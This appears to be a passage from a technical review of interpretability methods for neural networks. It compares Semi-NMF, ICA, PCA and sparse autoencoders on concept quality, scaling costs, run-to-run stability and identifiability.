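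The language-model judge seems a smaller concern. On 50 texts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human scores.

### Core and exclusive neurons for the days of the week

Because semi-NMF links concepts to neurons, researchers can study how related concepts share neurons. Shafran and colleagues factorized GPT-2 activations on 200 sentences about dates and times and found a separate concept for each day of the week. The seven concepts shared many of their most heavily weighted neurons, but overlapped little with randomly chosen concepts. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the five weekdays.

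The researchers then amplified core neurons, which belong to all seven concepts, and exclusive neurons, which belong to only one, in GPT-2 Large. The table gives the resulting changes in the logits of the day names, with the other six days averaged.

| Amplified neurons | Change for the named day | Average change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Exclusive to Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 |
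| Exclusive to Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Exclusive to Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Exclusive to Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Exclusive to Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Exclusive to Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Every exclusive group raised its own day, and the groups lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which slightly raised Wednesday, and Saturday's, which slightly raised Sunday. Tuesday's neurons worked mainly by suppressing the other days, but they still raised Tuesday by 3.8 relative to Monday, which multiplies the odds of "Tuesday" over "Monday" by about 45.

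Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Shafran and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent weekdays in general, which is plausible, but the published results cover only the names of days. If amplification also raised the logits of "January" and "table" by 5, the days would be about as likely relative to those words as before. The evidence for the exclusive neurons is stronger because it compares one day with another.

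### Merging concepts instead of splitting them

The researchers also factorized the concepts themselves to find broader ones. After learning a large dictionary V₀, they approximated its concept vectors with a smaller dictionary V₁:

A ≈ U₀V₀ᵀ and V₀ᵀ ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ, so A ≈ U₀U₁V₁ᵀ

Each row of U₁ gives the amount of each broad concept in one narrow concept, and U₀U₁ gives the amount of each broad concept in every token. They repeated this step to go from 400 concepts to 200, 100 and then 50, and used gradient descent to adjust all the levels together. In the sentences about time, concepts for single days merged into concepts for parts of the week, one of which responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend". The top level had a general concept for days of the week.

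CRAFT's recursion splits an unclear concept into narrower ones using activations from an earlier layer. Merging does the opposite, combining concepts within one layer without new activations. The researchers merge concepts to see how they are related, whereas CRAFT splits them to make them clearer.

Shrinking a dictionary from 400 concepts to 50 forces some concepts to merge, so a tree of concepts would appear even if the model had no hierarchy. Shafran and colleagues therefore tested whether broad concepts have the same effects as the narrow ones below them. They learned 500 narrow and 200 broad concepts from 873 sentences about objects and their parts, such as cars and tires. For each narrow concept, they found the ten tokens whose logits it raised most. They checked how many of these were among the 50 tokens that the broad concept above it raised most.

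The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly paired concepts. Narrow concepts under the same broad concept promoted almost entirely different tokens, so duplicate concepts don't explain the overlap.

Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model. However, the factorization fits each broad vector to the narrow vectors below it, so we should expect the two to promote some of the same tokens. A sum of a few unrelated concepts would also share effects with each of them. Comparing the real broad concepts with such sums would be a better control than random pairing.

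The weekday results also suggest an explanation for feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. If the model builds "Saturday" from neurons for days, weekends and Saturday itself, both the broad and narrow features could describe something real. The results don't rule out splitting that comes from SAE training.

### What if most neurons already have one job?

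Part of the case for neuron groups is that single neurons take part in many concepts. The late-2026 studies by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap weaken this argument, because they found that neurons mix concepts much less than was thought. If the same is true of Llama and Gemma, a group of 143 neurons may simply collect neurons that already represent related things, rather than separate concepts that were mixed together. For instance, each of the core weekday neurons could represent only weekdays.

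Groups would still help shorten descriptions, since a model uses very many neurons for each token. Semi-NMF also fits quite well with Cammarata's separate treatment of the two sides of a neuron. Its coefficients can't be negative, so each concept uses either the positive or negative side of a neuron, and a different concept can use the other side.

The steering experiment does not compare each full group with its most heavily weighted neuron alone, which would show how much the grouping adds. The group would be a more useful unit than its individual neurons if it worked much better than that one neuron, but if the two worked equally well, the factorization would mainly provide a list of related neurons.

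### Looking for unusual distributions

Independent component analysis (ICA), which came close to the SAE in the tests on text classifiers, is another candidate for generative models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, partly because training SAEs takes so much data and compute. They note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, required 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE and more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Their ICA fits used one million token vectors per layer.

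ICA relies on the idea that useful concepts are selective. A "rivers" concept should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Its coefficients then have a very different distribution from the bell curve that a random direction tends to give. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis:

κ = E[(u − ū)⁴] / Var(u)² − 3

For a bell curve, κ is 0. For a concept whose coefficient is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, κ is about 95. If we mix two independent concepts of this kind in equal amounts, κ falls to about 47, so looking for extreme values favours the separate concepts over the mixture.

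ICA first subtracts the average activation and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It then searches for the rotation that makes the distribution of the coefficients as far from a bell curve as possible. Liu and Han's algorithm replaces kurtosis with a related measure. Apart from the average, the result is again A ≈ UVᵀ. The coefficients can be negative, so the two ends of one component may need different labels. ICA can find at most as many concepts as there are dimensions, which rules out an overcomplete dictionary.

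Standard ICA software often fails on language models. Liu and Han made three changes:

1. **Equal lengths.** They scale every activation to length 1 before fitting, so that a few tokens with huge activations don't dominate.
2. **A looser stopping rule.** They accept a layer once 95% of its components have stopped changing, and flag the rest as unstable.
3. **Fewer components when necessary.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

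In GPT-2 Small, the first two changes raised the number of layers with an acceptable fit from two to ten out of 12.

### Can people label ICA components?

Annotators examined 50 random components from each model. They labeled 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. They also tested labels with pairs of similar sentences. One GPT-2 component labeled "After" scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign only shows which end of the component the label describes. Another component responded to advice about video games but scored close to zero on sentences of the same form about dinner or office work.

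A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 confident labels, and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partly supported. But this expert had seen the original labels, which makes agreement more likely. Liu and Han also didn't put SAE features through the same process, so these results show that experts can usually label ICA components, but not that ICA components are easier to label than SAE features.

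ICA's objective may favour concepts tied to particular words. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of context each component needed before it became active. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models). These components are easy to label because the cause is usually visible at or near the highlighted token. A concept such as uncertainty, which depends on a longer passage, has a less extreme distribution and is harder for both ICA and annotators to find.

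### ICA against public SAEs

The direct comparison uses two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations for SAEs. Sparse probing checks whether a few concepts contain enough information to classify a text. For a news topic such as "World", the researchers ranked the concepts by how much their average coefficients differed between World articles and others, then trained a simple classifier on only the top few. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA.

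In one Gemma layer, Liu and Han also tested SAE dictionaries cut to fewer features. These did worse than ICA, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the result.

The other test removes the concepts most closely associated with one topic. If the concepts are good, removing them should worsen the performance of a classifier for that topic without affecting classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than the SAEs for small and medium numbers of removed concepts, but the SAEs matched or beat it at larger numbers.

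We would expect this pattern from the sizes of the dictionaries. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA can find at most 2,304 components, while the SAE has about 16,000 features. The SAE may divide a topic among many narrow features, so removing five of them would leave most of the topic in place. But removing many ICA components deletes a large part of the activation. Liu and Han also cite a 2026 audit that found this test sensitive to its settings, and they treat the test as only one part of their evidence.

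ICA and the SAE often found related directions. In the random sample of GPT-2 components, the median cosine similarity to the closest SAE feature was 0.44, compared with about 0.15 if the SAE's roughly 32,000 directions were random. However, some components had no close match, and their nearest SAE feature was inactive on the token where the component was strongest. ICA therefore doesn't simply reproduce a subset of the SAE's features. It could be useful for a quick first look at a layer before training a larger dictionary.

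### Why earlier tests favoured SAEs

PCA and ICA had a poor reputation before this. Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline for their SAEs in 2023, and according to Barez and colleagues, the early studies found no gain in interpretability over SAEs. On the 2025 benchmark AxBench, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering. Shafran and colleagues cited these two studies as their reason for leaving PCA and ICA out of the steering comparison.

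The results in *ICA Lens* are consistent with AxBench, because PCA did poorly in both. A direction with high variance may not match a single concept. Suppose two independent concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their coefficients vary equally. PCA's main direction then mixes them, lying halfway between the two along (1.6, 0.8). ICA can recover both because it uses the shape of the distribution as well as the variance. PCA still beat SAEs on some of the localization tasks described earlier.

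The earlier and later findings on ICA do disagree. Liu and Han attribute this to the older standard software, which often fails to converge on language-model activations. Their own figures support this explanation, since only two of 12 GPT-2 layers met the usual convergence standard without their changes. But the evaluation also changed, from automated interpretability scores in the earlier work to human labels and SAEBench in *ICA Lens*. Liu and Han compare the old and new procedures only on convergence, so we can't tell how much of ICA's improvement comes from converging better.

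Another problem is that ICA assumes concepts occur independently, but concepts such as rivers and boats tend to appear in the same texts. Barez and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with a lot of unused potential.

### Semi-NMF with thousands of concepts

Researchers have tested larger Semi-NMF dictionaries on image models. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that splits each neuron into several parts, according to which neurons in the previous layer activate it. The parts add up to the original neuron, so the model's output doesn't change. As baselines, they ran Semi-NMF, PCA and many kinds of SAE on the vision transformer DINOv2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Semi-NMF and the SAEs had 6,144 concepts, and PCA had 192.

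Three vision-language models judged which of two concepts had the more coherent set of top images. The researchers repeated the comparison on a second vision transformer, trained on the ImageNet-21k dataset. They also measured clarity, which is the average CLIP similarity among a concept's top 30 images, and how accurately images could still be classified from DINOv2's rebuilt activations.

| Method | Comparisons won, DINOv2 | Comparisons won, ImageNet-21k model | Clarity, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Accuracy, DINOv2 |
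|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 42.8% | 39.8% | 59.9 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA | 53.9% | 42.3% | 62.8 | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 78.1% | 46.6% | 55.9 | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| Top-k SAE | 47.4% | 55.4% | 61.4 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8% | 62.8% | 64.8 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 66.9% | 79.1% | 68.0 | 100% | 84.3% |

Semi-NMF ranked first of 12 methods with the judges on DINOv2 but eighth on the other model. Even on DINOv2, its clarity was lower than that of the original neurons. The judges saw only the top nine images for each concept, so those images may have been very coherent while the ones just below were more mixed. Depending on the model and measure, Semi-NMF can rank first or near the bottom.

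Semi-NMF left 43% of the variance unexplained with 6,144 concepts, even though Gillis and Kumar's result implies that 769 are enough to reconstruct every 768-dimensional activation perfectly. The sign constraint therefore can't explain the error, so either the solver stopped far from the best solution or the implementation added some other restriction. A better solver could change both the reconstruction and the concepts, so these figures are weak evidence about what Semi-NMF can do at this size.

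Semi-NMF's concepts were also somewhat less consistent between runs than the Top-k SAE's, with an average similarity of 77% compared with 81%. A basic SAE with a sparsity penalty scored only 13%.

Bağcı and colleagues then tested DUNE on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, comparing it with SAEs and transcoders (networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features) but not with Semi-NMF or PCA. The evidence for Semi-NMF in generative models therefore still comes mainly from the experiments on neuron groups, which used dictionaries of at most 500 concepts. In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues judged Semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and noted that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Geva, who developed the method, co-wrote the review.

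## Do the methods scale, and do they find the same concepts twice?

The Semi-NMF benchmarks on language models used fewer than 500 concepts, while public SAEs have thousands. Memory is part of the reason, because a factorization normally stores a coefficient for every concept at every token. A larger dictionary may also be less reliable. If a second run on the same model returns different concepts, it is hard to treat either list as a description of the model.

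### Why language models seem to need more concepts

CRAFT can work with 25 concepts because they only have to describe what affects the score of one class. A general language model's hidden states have to help predict the next token in recipes, contracts and computer code. With only 25 concepts for all that text, most would probably describe patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as punctuation and proper nouns.

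SAE developers therefore use very large dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used one with 131,072 concepts for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

PCA and ordinary NMF cannot usefully grow this large. PCA can find at most *d* concepts in *d*-dimensional activations, because its concepts must be perpendicular to each other. NMF can use more than *d*, but the extra concepts cannot improve its reconstruction. With *d* concepts, it can already rebuild any non-negative A perfectly by making each neuron a concept, so that V is the identity matrix and U is A. For Semi-NMF, the corresponding limit is *d* + 1.

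If the model stores features in superposition, *d* concepts are too few. In the toy network that arranged five features in a pentagon, PCA could return at most two directions. Finding all five takes an overcomplete dictionary, but then the coefficients are no longer determined by the activation. Take the earlier dictionary of three vectors in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (1.2, 1.6). The coefficients

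(1.2 − 0.6*t*, 1.6 − 0.8*t*, *t*)

rebuild it exactly for every *t* from 0 to 2, and all of them are non-negative. Only a preference for sparsity singles out *t* = 2, where the third concept does all the work.

Sparsity is not always enough to separate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

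### The cost of storing every coefficient

Suppose we want 16,384 concepts for the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, and we use a billion tokens. At four bytes per number, the storage would be:

| Stored numbers | Size |
|---|---|
| All activations (A) | 9.2 terabytes |
| All coefficients (U) | 65.5 terabytes |
| Coefficients, if only 50 per token are non-zero | 0.3 terabytes |
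| The dictionary (V) | 0.15 gigabytes |
| Encoder and decoder weights of an SAE | 0.30 gigabytes |

The coefficients take up over 400,000 times as much space as the dictionary. Storing only the non-zero ones would save space, but in plain Semi-NMF most coefficients are above zero.

An SAE avoids the problem because it can compute the coefficients for any token when needed, using its roughly 75 million weights. It doesn't have to store the activations either. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M's activations for 512 million tokens while keeping only about 500,000 tokens' activations in a memory buffer. They drew random batches of 2,048 from the buffer and refilled it from the language model whenever it was half empty.

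Factorizations can work in a similar way. With U fixed, Semi-NMF sets V = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹, and both AᵀU and UᵀU are sums over tokens. An online version can therefore process the data in batches:

1. Run some text through the model and collect the activations.
2. Hold V fixed and solve for the coefficients of this batch.
3. Add the batch's contribution to the two running sums.
4. Update V from the sums, then discard the activations and coefficients.

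For 16,384 concepts, the two sums take about 1.2 gigabytes however many tokens we use. The result is approximate because the sums include coefficients that the solver computed with older versions of V. But factorization doesn't inherently require the 65 terabytes that the standard algorithm needs.

Computation is harder to avoid. One step of a simple solver takes about as much computation as a full pass through an SAE, so 100 steps per token would make the method roughly 100 times slower than an SAE. Bağcı and colleagues compared the running times of methods on DINOv2. Running the model alone on a batch of 256 images took 374 milliseconds. A standard SAE added about 34 milliseconds, while an SAE that chooses its concepts through repeated steps added 709. Semi-NMF added only 13 milliseconds, but that time excludes solving for the coefficients, which is the slow part.

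### Limits in practice

Researchers who apply factorizations to transformers have mostly used the standard algorithm. Shafran and colleagues cite an online method by Mairal and colleagues (2010) but leave scaling to later work because it needs more engineering. They also suggest replacing their multiplicative updates with projected gradient descent, which makes it easier to add penalties.

Bağcı and colleagues used projected gradients with 6,144 concepts, but their software kept the whole coefficient matrix on the graphics processor. This limited Semi-NMF to 400,000 tokens, for which the coefficients alone take 9.8 gigabytes. Their other methods could use two tokens from every ImageNet training image, or about 2.6 million. The smaller sample, and a sparsity penalty they added to Semi-NMF, may explain much of the 43% of variance that it left unexplained, which would make that result a poor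 guide to what a large factorization can do.

A billion tokens may be more than either kind of method needs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the model's predictions from rebuilt activations were only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and very close with 25 million. Scores on tests of whether single concepts could identify a topic also changed little. Using 5 million tokens would reduce the full coefficient matrix to 328 gigabytes, which is still too large for one graphics processor but which an ordinary server could hold.

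The choice of tokens matters too. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of tokens with samples whose tokens were as far apart as possible in activation space. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but in 79% of matched comparisons, a language model could describe the concepts from spread-out samples more accurately. The same choice arises when a factorization can hold only a few hundred thousand tokens. A spread-out sample would reduce the dominance of words like "the", but would include more of the extreme activations that distort squared error.

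### Small dictionaries for a chosen dataset

We could also describe only the text we care about, as Shafran and colleagues did with sentences about dates and times, instead of building a general dictionary. For a generative model, this is the closest equivalent of CRAFT's approach, with a topic or task in place of a class.

Small dictionaries can also be consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 concepts on sentences from the reasoning model ORZ-7B. Across five runs with different random seeds, on average, 93.3% of the concepts had a close match in another run.

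A small dictionary covers fewer concepts. One learned from sentences about dates contains nothing about legal language, and its coefficients don't show the gap. In the fire-engine example, the dictionary had a wheel, (2, 1, 0), and red paint, (0, 1, 2). If we apply it to a mirror with the activation (0, 3, 0), which is shiny but neither round nor red, the best non-negative fit is half a wheel and half a patch of paint. These coefficients look reasonable, but the squared reconstruction error is two thirds of the activation's squared length. Researchers who use a small dictionary on new text should therefore check the reconstruction error for each token.

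Narrow data also makes more concepts inseparable. If every text in the sample is about bank fraud, banking and crime always occur together, and the method may return them as one concept even if the model represents them separately. Someone would also have to match the dictionaries for different topics afterwards, as with CRAFT's separate runs for each class.

This approach suits questions that researchers already know how to ask, such as how a model represents weekdays. It is much less suited to finding unexpected behaviour, because researchers have to choose the text first.

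### How stable are the image methods?

In their 2023 comparison of image methods, Fel and colleagues also measured stability. They ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images and paired the concepts from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They then calculated the distance between the paired vectors, where a lower score means the method is more stable.

| Stability score | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
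|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| k-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

PCA returns the same answer every time on the same data, but it probably scored poorly because a slightly different sample can rotate two directions a long way when they account for almost equal variance.

Part of the advantage of k-means and NMF may come from using cosine similarity to compare concepts. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that this measure is misleading when activations lie far from zero. For example, the cluster centres (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different k-means centres was 0.36 before this correction and almost zero after it. PCA subtracts the average, but k-means and NMF as used for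 images do not, so k-means and NMF concepts would look fairly similar between runs even if they were poorly matched. The activations in a classifier's last layer are all non-negative, which should make the effect stronger.

### SAEs with different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose instead tested whether concepts stay the same when only the random starting weights change. They trained two Top-k SAEs, each with 32,768 concepts, on the same activations from Pythia-160M in the same order. They paired the concepts one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

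The SAEs shared only 42% of their concepts, and those with 131,072 concepts on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of matched concepts only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the concepts in each still had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more concepts could be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

Some of the unmatched concepts were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

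They also found that SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients were more stable than Top-k SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung note that Song and colleagues found the reverse in 2025. The Top-k SAE was also far more consistent than the penalized one in Bağcı and colleagues' test on DINOv2. Which design is more stable seems to depend on the training details.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 to test which concepts reappear across runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a concept had a match in about 75% of the other runs, though most concepts reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder vectors.

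The unstable concepts were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned parts of words more than three times as often. Removing unstable concepts also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

The individual concepts changed between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional subspace with three perpendicular concepts, while another has a concept pointing equally along all three, with coordinates (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). This concept lies entirely in the same subspace, but it counts as unmatched because its similarity to each of the original concepts is only 0.58. The overlap between subspaces supports interpreting such concepts as a group, as Shafran, Ronen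 and colleagues did with the local directions of their regions.

Important concepts can also be unstable. In Delisle and Tan's work on massive activations in GPT-2, the concepts whose removal did the most damage reappeared less often than randomly chosen ones. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding, because they removed random samples of concepts, which would seldom include many of the few with extreme effects.

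### Archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to make dictionaries more stable by tying each concept to the data. The method first runs k-means on the activations and stores the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix C. Each concept vector then has to be a weighted average of these centres:

Vᵀ = WC, where each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1

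This is close to Convex NMF, which averages the activations themselves. Using a limited number of centres avoids comparing every pair of tokens, and an encoder computes the coefficients as in any other SAE. Such a concept still can't be purer than the data it averages, so a relaxed version allows each vector to move a short distance δ away from its average:

Vᵀ = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ

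Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported much more consistent dictionaries on image models. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the improvement came from the initialisation. W starts as the identity matrix, so every run begins with the cluster centres as its concepts. Two runs that use the same centres therefore have identical dictionaries before training starts, whereas two ordinary SAEs start from different random vectors.

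They tested this on hidden states from Pythia-160M, with the average activation subtracted. When the archetypal runs shared their centres, the distance between their dictionaries stayed at zero throughout training. When they started from random values, the distance fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while for ordinary Top-k SAEs it fell to about 0.17. The archetypal constraint therefore made independent runs agree less in this setting. The test covered only one layer of a small model, but it was done directly on language, and it leaves little reason to expect a benefit there.

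A shared starting point can still be useful, because two teams that begin from the same centres will get similar dictionaries and can compare their labels. But their agreement isn't evidence that the concepts belong to the model. Neither is the consistency of PCA, which always gives the same result on fixed data, or of a factorization that always starts from the same k-means clusters.

### When is there only one answer?

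Running a method several times shows whether its results vary, while identifiability theory is the study of whether they could agree even in principle. A dictionary is identifiable if unlimited data and perfect training would leave only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the concepts.

Nelson and colleagues first prove that, for some dictionaries, any SAE encoder has an alternative that rebuilds the activations just as accurately but activates different concepts on some inputs. For example, with the dictionary of three vectors in two dimensions, if two concepts can be active at once, (2, 2) is either 2 of the first plus 2 of the second, or 0.5 of the first plus 2.5 of the third. Training a Top-k SAE doesn't favor either one. So even if two runs find the same dictionary, they may describe the same token differently.

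Their positive result shows that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign, under four assumptions:

- **Accurate reconstruction.** The error is small on practically every input. The difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero as this error does.
- **Distinct concepts.** Take all the concepts active on either of two inputs. For any coefficients **z** on these concepts, the squared length of the sum **z**Vᵀ must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of **z**.
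- **Varied combinations.** No two concepts always occur together, and some pairs of inputs have no active concepts in common.
- **Varied amounts.** Within each combination, the coefficients vary freely instead of keeping a fixed ratio.

The three-vector dictionary fails the test for distinct concepts because its vectors, weighted by 0.6, 0.8 and −1, sum to zero. The other assumptions are also hard to meet in language models. If even one concept is active on every token, any two inputs share a concept, and real SAEs leave a substantial error.

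The same paper's experiments show how far practice is from the theory. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 concepts, 40 of them active at a time, and added three changes one after another. The last column gives the number of active concepts that two runs share, divided by the number active in either run.

| Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active concepts |
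|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty for indistinct concepts added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two ordinary SAEs share only about 23 of the 40 active concepts for a typical token. Allowing negative coefficients raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty, which follows most directly from the theorem, then lowered it. The five-step encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but it gave the least consistent results on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties.

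Negative coefficients improve results, but methods based on NMF can't use them. These methods instead use pairs of opposite concepts, which violate the usual conditions for a unique solution.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will find the same concepts as one trained on all of it, provided that training succeeds and the concepts are identifiable. Their experiments suggest that finding the same concepts takes much more data than reconstructing well. In Gemma-2-2B, after 5 million tokens of training, only 2% of concepts closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million, 29% did.

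Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to prove such results for many methods, including dictionary learning and ICA. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask which transformations of the concepts could not be detected from the activations. Such a transformation must turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another, and one permitted way of mixing them into another. If only trivial transformations do both, the concepts are identifiable.

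For example, suppose the concepts are independent, each follows a normal distribution with the same variance, and the model mixes them linearly. Rotating the concepts gives new ones with the same properties, and reversing the rotation in the mixing step leaves the activations unchanged, so no amount of data can reveal the original concepts. If the distributions are not normal, a rotation generally makes the concepts dependent on each other, which is why ICA can recover the original ones.

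Squires and Ravikumar assume that we know the exact distribution of the activations, so we can't use their theorem to work out how many tokens a method needs. They also assume that every permitted mixing process consists of a step that loses no information, followed by the same kind of noise. A proof of identifiability applies only if the model's concepts meet the assumptions, such as the independence that ICA requires.

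Plain Semi-NMF fails even on the three-row example, because its constraints allow several exact solutions. More data or a better solver would not remove this ambiguity, so a larger Semi-NMF dictionary would need sparsity or another constraint to have a chance of finding the same concepts twice.
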